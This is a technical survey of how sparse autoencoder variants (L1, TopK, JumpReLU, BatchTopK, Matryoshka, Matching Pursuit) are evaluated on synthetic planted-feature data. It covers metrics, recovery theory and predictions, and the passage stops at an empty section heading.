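# Which sparse autoencoder advantages hold when synthetic data vary in sparsity, correlation, width and nonlinearity

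## How planted features are used to test sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer produces for one token of text. In GPT-2 Small, for example, each vector has 768 numbers. The SAE rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one thing the model represents, such as "this token is a comma", so that a person can read off what an activation contains.

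According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and the length along that direction gives the concept's strength. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model has more of these directions than dimensions, so the directions must overlap, and that this works because only a few are active at once. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, write the combined hypothesis as $x = Dz$. The columns of $D$ are unit-length concept directions, which far outnumber the dimensions of $x$, and no two overlap by more than a small $\varepsilon$. Only a few entries of $z$ are nonzero. An SAE must find both $D$ and $z$ from $x$ alone.

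Researchers have proposed many SAE variants, most with a reported advantage over an earlier one, but these advantages are hard to check.

### Why real activations cannot settle which variant is better

Nobody has the list of features that a language model represents, so designers use proxies to evaluate SAEs. The oldest is reconstruction, which measures how closely the weighted sum matches the original activation when only a given number of latents, the SAE's hidden units, may be active. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in a footnote to *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation. Such an SAE would have found no structure.

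Proxies that measure meaning more directly also have problems. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and compared them with handicapped versions. In one version, every learned direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point (cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones). The handicapped SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 on predicting known concepts from latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing the model's answers. These results need cautious reading, because a cosine of 0.8 leaves real room for learning, and SAEs with fully frozen directions reconstructed much less well, explaining 0.58 of the variance against 0.85. Still, tying the directions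 to random vectors barely changed these scores, so they are poor tools for ranking two well-trained variants.

Language-model tests of SAEs are also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited SAEBench, the standard suite of these tests. One part of the audit compared four SAEs of the same type that differed in one setting, each trained with three seeds. Only seven of 34 metrics distinguished among the four SAEs better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the other metrics, a different SAE scored best with each seed.

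Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, suggest checking instead whether independent training runs converge on the same directions. This consistency is desirable, and their synthetic tests support it as a stand-in for recovery. But two runs can make the same systematic mistake, and several known SAE failures are systematic.

To test an SAE with synthetic data, the experimenter chooses a set of directions, builds artificial activations from them, trains the SAE on the activations alone, and compares what it learned with the chosen directions. These directions are called planted features, and the full procedure that produces the data, including its settings, is called the generator. Planted features can also be used to test proxy metrics. Chanin built a "perfect oracle", an SAE that holds the planted directions and returns their exact activations, but it scored below 11 of 35 trained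 SAEs on SAEBench's spurious correlation removal metric.

Results from planted features are established only for the kinds of data that were generated. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes its synthetic benchmark as a lower-bound test, because an SAE that fails when the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. This seems right for SAE variants designed around that hypothesis, but failure is weaker evidence against a variant designed for other kinds of data. Success on the benchmark doesn't show that an SAE will work on a real model, since it can recover every planted feature and still miss whatever a language model does that the generator leaves out.

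### The standard generator, with one sample by hand

Nearly all of these experiments build on one formula:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i \, c_i \, f_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ fires in this sample and 0 otherwise, $c_i$ is its magnitude when it fires, and $f_i$ is its direction, a unit vector in $d$ dimensions. With $N$ larger than $d$, the planted features are in superposition. Some generators add a constant bias vector.

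Studies differ in how they choose which features fire, the features' magnitudes and their directions. Korznikov and colleagues let each of 3,200 features fire independently, draw magnitudes from a log-normal distribution, and choose random directions in 100 dimensions. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, make exactly $K$ features fire in every sample and draw their coefficients from a normal distribution. About half of the coefficients are therefore negative, although a standard latent can only output zero or a positive number. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use positive magnitudes and add dependencies between features.

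A case small enough for pencil and paper has four features in three dimensions:

$$f_1=(1,0,0),\quad f_2=(0,1,0),\quad f_3=(0,0,1),\quad f_4=(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$$

Three dimensions hold only three mutually perpendicular directions, so the fourth has to overlap with something. Its cosine similarity is 0.6 with $f_1$ and 0.8 with $f_2$. Suppose the random draw makes features 1 and 4 fire, with magnitudes 2 and 1. Then

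$$x = 2\,(1,0,0) + 1\,(0.6,\,0.8,\,0) = (2.6,\,0.8,\,0).$$

The SAE receives only the three numbers on the right. The combination $2.6f_1 + 0.8f_2$ also uses two features and gives the same three numbers, so no method could tell from this sample alone whether features 1 and 4 or features 1 and 2 were active. The ambiguity is worse here than in realistic data because three of the four directions lie in one plane. Other samples resolve it. For example, when feature 4 fires alone, a dictionary that contains $f_4$ needs one latent to reproduce the sample, and a dictionary without $f_4$ needs two. Only sparsity across the whole data set indicates which directions the experimenter planted.

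### Six variants on the same sample

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the activation into latents $z$, and a decoder, which turns the latents back into an approximate activation $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma(p), \qquad p = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the learned directions, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that sets most entries to zero. Training minimises the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$, often plus a penalty for using many latents. Several variants add an auxiliary loss to revive "dead" latents, which no longer activate.

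To show how the variants differ, we start with an SAE whose four latents already have the planted encoder and decoder directions, with all biases at zero. The encoder takes the dot product of $x$ with each direction, which gives pre-activations $p = (2.6,\ 0.8,\ 0,\ 2.2)$, while the true coefficients are $(2, 0, 0, 1)$. Latent 2 has a pre-activation of 0.8 only because $f_4$ has a positive dot product with $f_2$. Much of the difference between variants is in how they treat false signals like this one.

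The L1 variant is the original baseline:

$$z_i = \max(0, p_i), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

On the sample it leaves three latents active, including latent 2, which should be inactive. Training can turn latent 2 off by lowering the encoder biases. A bias of −1 everywhere gives $(1.6, 0, 0, 1.2)$, which removes the false signal but also subtracts 1 from every activation that survives. The penalty worsens this reduction, usually called shrinkage, because it penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence.

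Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, separate the two decisions. Their JumpReLU variant learns a threshold $\theta_i$ for each latent and penalises the number of active latents, $\|z\|_0$, whatever their size:

$$z_i = p_i \ \text{ if } p_i > \theta_i, \ \text{ otherwise } 0, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$$

With thresholds of 1, the sample becomes $(2.6, 0, 0, 2.2)$, with the right latents active and no shrinkage. But a count changes in jumps, so it provides no gradient for the thresholds. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use a straight-through estimator, which substitutes a smoothed gradient whenever a pre-activation falls near its threshold.

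TopK drops the penalty altogether. Gao and colleagues, taking up an idea from 2013, keep the $k$ largest pre-activations in each sample and set the rest to zero:

$$z = \text{TopK}(p), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2$$

With $k=2$, TopK again gives $(2.6, 0, 0, 2.2)$ for the hand sample. But $k$ is the same for every sample, while the number of active features varies. In a second sample, feature 2 fires alone with magnitude 1, so $p = (0, 1, 0, 0.8)$. TopK with $k=2$ wrongly keeps latent 4 as well as latent 2. With $k=1$ it would get this sample right but lose feature 4 in the first.

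Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a batch of $n$ samples at once:

$$z_{ij} = p_{ij} \ \text{ if } p_{ij} \text{ is among the } n \times k \text{ largest in the batch, otherwise } 0$$

If BatchTopK allows three active latents across the two samples, an average of 1.5 each, it keeps the three largest pre-activations (2.6, 2.2 and 1.0), which is correct for both samples. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference in optimisation terms, with TopK constraining the sparsity of each sample separately, whereas BatchTopK constrains the average across the batch. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the batch rule, so a trained BatchTopK SAE works like a JumpReLU SAE whose latents share one threshold.

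Matryoshka SAEs change the loss and leave the activation function open. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, require several nested prefixes of the latent list to reconstruct the input, each without help from the latents after it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2, \qquad \hat{x}_m = \text{reconstruction from the first } m \text{ latents}$$

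Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce absorption, in which a latent for a specific feature fires in place of the latent for its general parent. In a model trained on children's stories, for example, a latent for female words stopped firing on "Lily" because a separate Lily latent already covered that case. In a Matryoshka SAE, the shorter prefixes of the latent list must reconstruct the input without a Lily latent, so the general latent has to keep firing. This nested loss can be combined with different activation functions. The Matryoshka experiments on Gemma used BatchTopK, and the planted-feature experiment used ReLU. Comparisons labelled "Matryoshka against BatchTopK" therefore often test two losses with the same selection rule.

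Matching Pursuit, which Costa and colleagues adapted from classical signal processing, replaces the encoder with a sequence of choices. It starts from the residual $r_0 = x$ and at each step picks the direction $w_j$ that fits the residual best, then subtracts that direction's contribution:

$$j_t = \arg\max_j \, w_j^{\top} r_t, \qquad r_{t+1} = r_t - (w_{j_t}^{\top} r_t)\, w_{j_t}$$

On the hand-worked sample, Matching Pursuit first picks latent 1 with a coefficient of 2.6, leaving a residual of $(0, 0.8, 0)$. It then picks latent 2, which fits this residual better than latent 4 does (0.8 against 0.64). This reconstructs the sample perfectly but with the wrong second feature, while TopK picks the right features but reconstructs $(3.92, 1.76, 0)$ instead of $(2.6, 0.8, 0)$. A trained encoder would correct much of TopK's over-counting, so one sample with hand-set weights isn't enough to rank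 the two methods. It does show that a method can be better at reducing error without being better at finding planted features.

### Four settings with two senses each

*Sparsity* may refer to the data or to the SAE. True sparsity, $K$, is the number of planted features active in a sample, and L0 is the average number of latents active per sample. $K$ can be exact, as in O'Neill and colleagues' data, or an average, as in Korznikov and colleagues' data, where 3,200 features that each fire with probability 0.00625 give an average of 20 per sample. Experimenters set L0 directly in TopK, BatchTopK and Matching Pursuit SAEs, but in L1 and JumpReLU SAEs they can reach a chosen L0 only by tuning $\lambda$. Comparisons at unequal L0 have been a recurring weakness. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda criticize the original JumpReLU evaluation for comparing SAEs of noticeably different sparsity. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso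 address this by adjusting $\lambda$ automatically during training until L0 reaches a target. However, there is not always a single correct L0 to aim for. The documentation for their benchmark, Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench*, gives an average of about 34 active features, or about 25 counting only the 4,096 most frequent, one for each latent in the recommended SAE.

Two planted features have a firing correlation if they tend to be active in the same samples, and a directional correlation if their vectors have a cosine similarity away from zero. The directions of features 1 and 4 above overlap by 0.6 however often the two fire together. The distinction matters most for hierarchies, because two papers that report results on "hierarchical features" may have varied different things. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues plant a tree based on firing, in which a child feature can be active only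 when its parent is. Costa and colleagues use a definition based on direction, in which directions must be perpendicular between levels of the tree and may overlap within a level.

*Size* may refer to the number of planted features or to the SAE's width, which is its number of latents. Korznikov and colleagues set both to 3,200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plant 16,384 features and recommend a width of 4,096 because, they argue, SAEs for language models are always narrower than the unknown number of true features. Complete recovery is then impossible, and the squared error rewards hedging, in which one latent mixes several correlated features because the mixture reconstructs better than any one of them. An SAE's width also isn't evidence of how many features exist. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that Google released the Gemma Scope SAEs with a warning that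 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features. Superposition also depends on the dimension $d$. For random directions, the typical worst overlap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ and grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features $N$, so halving $d$ increases overlap far more than doubling $N$.

*Nonlinearity* may refer to the encoder or to the data. O'Neill and colleagues keep the data linear, with $x$ a weighted sum, and ask whether a more powerful encoder, such as a multilayer network, infers the coefficients better than the usual single layer. Making the data nonlinear means planting concepts that are not single directions. Costa and colleagues list reported examples of such concepts from real networks, including days of the week, which seem to occupy more than one dimension. Matching Pursuit is relevant to both kinds of nonlinearity. Its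 encoder is nonlinear because each residual depends on the earlier choices, and its designers argue that it can therefore find features that no linear readout of $x$ would. Its performance on linear data does not settle that claim.

### What the metrics measure

Explained variance is the share of the data's variance that the SAE reconstructs:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}$$

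Explained variance is calculated without using the planted features, and it can be high when recovery is poor. When Korznikov and colleagues gave their features unequal firing rates, three of the four variants they trained explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

The other metrics compare latents with planted features. In the literature, "MCC" (mean correlation coefficient) refers to two different quantities. Song and colleagues, and later Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, use dictionary MCC, which compares directions. They pair each latent with at most one planted feature so that the total similarity is as large as possible, then average the absolute cosine similarity over the pairs. O'Neill and colleagues use the same one-to-one pairing but average absolute Pearson correlations, and they apply the formula to both dictionary vectors and activations. The activation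 version, code MCC, measures whether a latent's values rise and fall with the coefficients of its planted feature. An SAE with perfect directions and a useless encoder would score 1 on dictionary MCC and close to 0 on code MCC, so a code MCC from one paper can't be compared with a dictionary MCC from another.

MMCS, the mean maximum cosine similarity, is more lenient than dictionary MCC because it doesn't require one-to-one pairs. It takes each planted feature's highest cosine similarity with any latent, then averages these values. Korznikov and colleagues use this highest similarity to measure the recovery of each feature. Suppose an SAE hedges between features 1 and 4 of the hand example with one latent pointing midway between them. That latent has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each, so MMCS counts it as two good recoveries, while dictionary MCC can match it to only one feature. (If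 the features were perpendicular, the similarity would be 0.71.) Even random latents score well above zero on MMCS. With 3,200 of them in 100 dimensions, a planted feature's closest latent will have a cosine similarity of roughly a third by chance.

Firing F1 measures how well a latent detects its matched feature, based only on whether each is active and not on magnitude. If the latent fires in 100 samples, the feature in 80, and both together in 60, precision is 60/100, recall is 60/80, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.67. Absorption lowers recall on the parent feature because the parent's latent does not fire when an absorbing child is active. Firing when the feature is absent lowers precision. In the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, each latent is matched to the planted feature it resembles most, so two latents may share a match. A separate uniqueness score measures how often that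 happens.

### The claims, and what would count as keeping them

The table lists the advantages claimed for each variant and the measurement on planted data that is relevant to each claim. The claims come from each variant's designers, except for L1, where they come from later users.

| Variant | Claimed advantage | Where its designers showed it | Relevant measure on planted data |
|---|---|---|---|
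| L1 | Simple penalty with a usable gradient; serves as the baseline | Language models | Baseline for all measures |
| TopK | Better reconstruction than L1 at equal L0, by a margin that grows with scale; no shrinkage | GPT-2 Small, GPT-4 | Explained variance |
| JumpReLU | Reconstruction at least as good as TopK's at equal L0 | Gemma 2 9B | Explained variance |
| BatchTopK | Better reconstruction than TopK at equal average L0; comparable to JumpReLU | GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B | Explained variance, above all when $K$ varies by sample |
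| Matryoshka | Less absorption and better concept detection, for a small loss in reconstruction | Gemma 2 2B, a small story model, a planted tree | Dictionary MCC and firing F1 on parent and child features |
| Matching Pursuit | Captures hierarchical and nonlinearly accessible features; each added latent lowers the error | Planted trees, vision models | Dictionary MCC and firing F1; explained variance |

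The claims for TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK are mainly about reconstruction. If one of them scores lower than the others on dictionary MCC, the result is informative but does not refute those claims. Any ranking of these architectures has to specify the metric, because the order can reverse under a different one.

Variant A's advantage over variant B on a given metric *persists* if A still leads after one generator setting changes, with L0 and width matched and a gap larger than the spread across training seeds. It *reverses* if B leads under the same conditions. It *vanishes* if the gap shrinks to within that spread, which is a weaker result than a reversal. It is *untested* for a setting if nobody has trained both variants on data in which that setting differs. A *regime* is a region of generator settings within which the ranking stays the same.

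Even at matched L0 and width, a comparison between SAE variants may be unfair because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cautions, the results also depend on the training and evaluation protocol. The planted-feature studies support this. In JumpReLU, the bandwidth sets how close to its threshold a pre-activation must be to influence training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used 0.001 on Gemma activations, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso retuned it to 1.0 for synthetic data. They also gave Matryoshka a new auxiliary loss, computed separately for each prefix, which left fewer latents dead and improved its scores, especially at low L0. Both changes are reasonable, but they mean that two studies can use the same variant name for SAEs trained quite differently. A reversal between studies is therefore weaker evidence than a reversal within one.

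## What recovery theory predicts about sparsity, width and the encoder

Some results of planted-feature experiments are predictable before anyone trains an SAE. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries, sets limits that apply to every variant. Suppose at most $K$ of $N$ features fire in a sample and the activation has $d$ dimensions. As O'Neill and colleagues state the condition, the coefficients are recoverable with high probability when

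$$d > C\,K \log\frac{N}{K}$$

for some constant $C$. The quantity $K\log(N/K)$ is roughly the logarithm of the number of ways to choose $K$ features out of $N$, so the activation needs enough dimensions to tell those choices apart.

The directions must also be well spread. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, require that $\|Bv\| \ge \gamma\|v\|$ for every vector $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries, where $B$ holds the directions and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The limit is $2K$ because two codes with $K$ nonzero entries each can differ in $2K$ places. If $B$ maps their difference to zero, both codes give the same activation. The four-feature example above violates this condition because $0.6f_1 + 0.8f_2 - f_4 = 0$, so the hand-worked sample was ambiguous.

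The table below applies the condition to the main testbeds, including one by Chen and colleagues with 4,096 features in 128 dimensions.

| Testbed | $N$ | $d$ | $K$ | $K\ln(N/K)/d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 (average) | 1.02 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, small | 16 | 8 | 3 | 0.63 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, large | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 0.39 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 (average) | 0.27 |
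| Chen and colleagues | 4,096 | 128 | 3 | 0.17 |

These ratios are a rough scale, calculated here with the constant set to 1. The real constant depends on the recovery method and the tolerable error, so a ratio below 1 doesn't guarantee recovery. The condition also assumes that the directions are known. The ratios are still useful for comparing datasets. On this scale, Korznikov and colleagues' data are about six times as demanding as Chen and colleagues', so the poor recovery in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments may come partly from the data and not only from the SAEs.

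### What a one-pass encoder cannot do

O'Neill and colleagues prove that a standard SAE encoder, which applies a single linear map and a fixed nonlinearity, can't recover the right coefficients for every $K$-sparse code when $K \ge 2$ and $d < N$, even when those coefficients are recoverable in principle. They call the difference between the encoder's codes and the best codes that an unrestricted search could find the amortisation gap.

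The four-feature example shows why. Let $w$ be the encoder direction of latent 2, which should return the magnitude of feature 2.

- When feature 2 fires alone, the latent must return its magnitude, so $w \cdot f_2 = 1$.
- When features 1 and 2 fire together, the answer must not change, so $w \cdot f_1 = 0$.
- By the same reasoning, $w \cdot f_4 = 0$.

But $f_4 = 0.6f_1 + 0.8f_2$, so $w \cdot f_4 = 0.8$ and no choice of $w$ works. In general, each of the $N$ latents would have to respond only to its own feature, so the table of responses would be an $N \times N$ matrix of rank $N$. The pre-activations come from a $d$-dimensional vector, so their rank is at most $d$.

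O'Neill and colleagues write the proof for ReLU, but the argument also applies to JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK, because these variants change which pre-activations are set to zero and leave the rest unchanged.

The amortisation-gap theorem is compatible with earlier proofs that ReLU autoencoders recover sparse codes, because those proofs use a weaker standard of recovery. They assume that the encoder starts close to the true dictionary and that the codes come from a particular random distribution, and they show only that the answers are approximately right with high probability. The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible code, so an encoder can fail this standard and still be right on nearly all the samples it receives.

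Many users don't need exact coefficients, since knowing whether a feature fired is often enough. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) study this easier task in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* and still find that a linear readout needs many more dimensions than a nonlinear search. About $K^2 \log N$ dimensions are enough for a linear readout to work on every $K$-sparse input, and at least on the order of $\frac{K^2}{\log K}\log\frac{N}{K}$ are necessary. A nonlinear search needs only about $K\log(N/K)$. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions a search needs and nearly quadruples those a linear readout needs.

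The $K^2$ comes from interference. Each active feature that overlaps with a latent's encoder direction adds a little to that latent's pre-activation. In the worst case all $K$ contributions have the same sign, so each must be smaller than about $1/K$, and random directions overlap that little only when $d$ grows with $K^2$. Garg and colleagues show that choosing the directions more carefully barely reduces the $d$ required. If $d$ is too small, some latent overlaps noticeably with at least $2K$ other features, and at least $K$ of those overlaps have the same sign.

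They also prove that adding a bias and any increasing activation function doesn't change the bound. This result covers L1, JumpReLU and trained BatchTopK SAEs, which all compare each latent with a fixed threshold. It is less clear whether it covers TopK, because TopK's threshold varies with the sample and the proof assumes a fixed one.

For random data the handicap is much smaller. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes the set of active features first and then draws the directions at random. Without noise, a one-pass readout then keeps every coefficient within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, with failure probability at most $\delta$, if

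$$d \ge \frac{2K}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

This grows with $K$ instead of $K^2$, because random overlaps have mixed signs and partly cancel. Most planted-feature tests use random directions and random firing, so they are close to this average case. If features that fire together also point in similar directions, the overlaps cancel less and the guarantee no longer applies.

The average case also indicates how hard each testbed is for a one-pass encoder. With random directions and magnitudes of 1, the interference on a latent is typically about $\sqrt{K/d}$. For the sizes used by Chen and colleagues, this is 0.15, and the largest false signal among 4,096 latents would be a little over half the size of a true one. For the sizes used by Korznikov and colleagues, it is 0.45, and the largest of 3,200 false signals would be around 1.5, well above a true signal. A trained encoder can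 do better than this simple readout, but it has far more interference to correct in the second case.

Matching Pursuit avoids these limits because it makes several passes, and once it subtracts a feature's contribution, that feature stops interfering with the rest. Vompa proposes another multi-pass encoder, IHT-SAE, which revises all the coefficients at every step and then keeps the $k$ largest. The two designs should suit different data. Greedy subtraction is known to work well when the sorted coefficients fall off steeply, because the largest feature is then easy to identify and the smaller ones hardly distort its estimate. When several features have similar strength, an early mistake is more likely, and Matching Pursuit can't undo it. Any advantage of Matching Pursuit may therefore depend on the generator's magnitude distribution, which few comparisons vary.

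### When the planted directions minimise the loss

An SAE must also learn the right directions, but its loss does not measure whether it has. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines when the planted directions minimise the reconstruction error. The SAE has no biases and no sparsity penalty, and its decoder is the transpose of its encoder. In the data, features fire independently and no two directions have a positive cosine similarity.

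They prove that the planted directions are optimal in the limit of extreme sparsity. In that limit, nearly every nonempty sample contains a single feature. The matching latent returns the feature's magnitude exactly, and every other latent gets a pre-activation of zero or less, which ReLU sets to zero. The error is therefore zero. They also prove that when the SAE's width equals $N$, this is the only optimal solution, up to reordering the latents.

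The condition on cosines can hold for at most $2d$ features in $d$ dimensions, because by a standard result in geometry any larger set of directions has some positive overlaps. Every testbed in the table except the smallest has more features than that, and so does Cui and colleagues' synthetic experiment, with 200 features in 20 dimensions. With positive overlaps, a bias-free ReLU SAE gives false signals even on samples with one feature. Cui and colleagues note that TopK and JumpReLU can sometimes remove these false signals, so the limit of extreme sparsity may still be easy for SAEs that use them.

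Recovery breaks down once features fire together. Suppose three features have directions 120° apart in a plane and magnitudes 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. An SAE with exactly these directions estimates the magnitudes as 0.3, 0 and 0. The squared error in the coefficients is 0.50, but the squared reconstruction error is only 0.03. Errors along overlapping directions cancel when the decoder adds them up, so they add little to the loss.

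Cui and colleagues also claim that, for regular arrangements like this one, the planted directions at their original length minimise the loss at every level of sparsity, but this is doubtful. Their proof shows only that the average residual is zero, which doesn't establish a minimum, and the 120° case is a counterexample. When two of the three features fire together with magnitude 1, the SAE returns an activation half as long as the true one. Lengthening all the weights by a small amount reduces that error in proportion to the change, while the error it adds on single-feature samples grows only with the square of the change. The loss therefore falls, so the original weights weren't a minimum. The broader conclusion still holds, because the amortisation gap already rules out exact recovery when features fire together.

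As a remedy they propose reweighting: multiplying the reconstruction error in each dimension of the activation by a weight, with smaller weights for dimensions that mix more features. They show that the difference between the loss and the true coefficient error is

$$e^{\top}(W^{\top}\Gamma^2 W - I)\,e,$$

where $e$ is the error in the coefficients, $W$ holds the planted directions and $\Gamma$ the weights. At extreme sparsity $e$ is zero and the weights have nothing to fix, so reweighting should help only when more features fire together, a pattern that Cui and colleagues report in their own synthetic data.

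There are two reasons to expect reweighting to have a modest effect. First, $W^{\top}\Gamma^2 W$ has rank at most $d$ and the identity matrix $I$ has rank $N$, so no weights can close the gap for every possible error. Second, the weights in the synthetic tests come from each dimension's variance. In a generator with many random directions, every dimension has about the same variance, so the weights are nearly equal and the reweighted SAE is almost the same as the ordinary one.

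### What the best dictionary looks like as width grows

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, drops the assumption that features fire independently. He also replaces the encoder with codes that minimise the reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. At a minimum of this idealised problem, any two latents $i$ and $j$, whose directions are separated by an angle $\theta_{ij}$, must have $-\cos\theta_{ij}$ between the smallest and largest values of $z_j/\bar{z}_j - 1$ across the samples in which latent $i$ is off. Here $z_j$ is latent $j$'s activation and $\bar{z}_j$ is its average over all samples.

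If the features are independent, feature $j$ still takes its full range of values, from zero to its maximum, while feature $i$ is off. If $j$ is off at least half the time, its maximum is at least twice its average, so the permitted range includes everything from −1 to 1, which allows any angle. Directional correlation alone therefore doesn't make the planted solution unstable.

A parent feature and its child fail this condition. When the parent "dog" is off, the child "labrador" is always off too, so the only value is −1 and the cosine would have to be exactly 1. Unless the two directions are identical, the loss can always fall further. Two alternatives are stable. In feature splitting, the dictionary has a latent for each kind of dog and none for dogs in general. In absorption, the "dog" latent does not fire on labradors. Either way, the latents become mutually exclusive, which the condition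 allows. On this account, absorption is a property of the loss minimum, so longer training or a better encoder won't remove it, though a change to the loss, such as Matryoshka's, might.

A related problem is that an L1 SAE wider than the number of planted features can lower its penalty by learning combinations of them. The hand-worked sample $(2.6, 0.8, 0)$ contains features 1 and 4 with magnitudes 2 and 1, which gives an L1 penalty of 3. A spare latent in the sample's direction would reconstruct it with a single activation of 2.72, reducing the penalty to 2.72. Dorrell shows that, with unlimited width, there is always an optimal dictionary that gives each ray of data its own latent.

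Peng and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion from different assumptions. They limit the number of active latents to $K$ instead of penalising the total activation. Under that limit, the planted dictionary already reconstructs every sample perfectly, so combining features has no advantage. For SAEs with fewer latents than there are features, they prove that the learned directions approximate the most prevalent features, and that wider SAEs recover more of them. The proof excludes features that always fire together, since no method could separate them. An extension to parent and child features predicts that a parent lost to splitting will return at larger widths.

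This conflicts with Peng and colleagues' expectation that splitting continues indefinitely, for which they have some evidence. In SAEs for two text-embedding models, with widths from 512 to 131,072, recovery at every level of three hierarchies was best at one of the two largest widths. Each theory may be right about its own objective. If so, extra width should harm L1 SAEs more than TopK or BatchTopK SAEs with L0 set close to $K$. Results for narrow SAEs are harder to predict, because the theorem guarantees only a cosine similarity above some level, which allows moderate hedging.

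### Predictions for planted data

The theorems give predictions that planted data can refute:

| Change to the data or SAE | Expected result | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| More active features, same $N$ and $d$ | Multi-pass encoders gain on one-pass encoders in code MCC and firing F1 | The gap stays flat while $K\ln(N/K)/d$ is still well below 1 |
| Features almost never fire together | Differences between encoders, and any benefit from reweighting, vanish | A variant keeps a clear lead with one feature per sample |
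| Magnitudes become more equal | Matching Pursuit loses ground to other multi-pass encoders | Its lead doesn't depend on magnitudes |
| Children fire only with their parents | L1 SAEs lose recall on parents, even with a better encoder | A better encoder alone restores recall |
| Width rises above $N$ | L1 SAEs learn combinations; SAEs with L0 near $K$ do so less | Both degrade equally |
| Width falls below $N$, with L0 near $K$ | The most frequent features survive | Recovery is unrelated to frequency |

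A prediction could fail even if the theorem behind it is correct. Dorrell, like Cui and colleagues, describes minima of a loss, and Peng and colleagues assume that training gets within a constant factor of the lowest loss. None of them proves that gradient descent gets there. Dorrell's guarantee that every local minimum is global requires a width of at least $n(n+1)/2$ for $n$ training samples, or about 500 billion latents for a million samples. He found that an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small met his condition in each of 14 million pairs of latents, but the condition is necessary, not sufficient, so a poor solution could also meet it.

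With planted data, an experimenter can tell whether an SAE failed to recover the true directions because of its training or its loss. The experimenter sets the decoder to the planted directions, fits the encoder to them, and compares the loss with that of an SAE trained in the ordinary way. If the planted directions give the lower loss, training missed a better solution, but if the trained SAE does, minimising the loss leads away from the planted directions.

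## Sweeps with features that fire independently

*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, 2022) trained L1 SAEs on planted features, varying the penalty and the SAE's width, and scored recovery with mean max cosine similarity (MMCS). Korznikov and colleagues object that early tests of this kind used only about two features per dimension, which makes recovery easier than in a language model. Later sweeps use up to 32 features per dimension.

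*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the later sweeps, comparing six existing designs with the paper's own, ConSDL, in 16 settings. The sweep is a useful check on the smaller studies because one team trained every design under one protocol.

| Study | Features and dimensions | Active per sample | What varies | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | 16 in 8 by default | Exactly 3 by default | Features, dimensions, $K$, firing rates | 5 in the main comparison |
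| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 in 100 | 20 on average | Firing rates | No spread across seeds given |
| Choi and colleagues | 3,072 to 12,288 in 768 | 60 on average | Number of features, firing rates | 3 per setting |

When features fire independently, they have no parent-child relationships or other patterns of co-occurrence, so there is no statistical reason for feature hedging or absorption in an SAE with enough latents. If the SAE still misses the planted features, either its encoder infers the coefficients badly or its training hasn't found their directions.

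### A better encoder with and without the right dictionary

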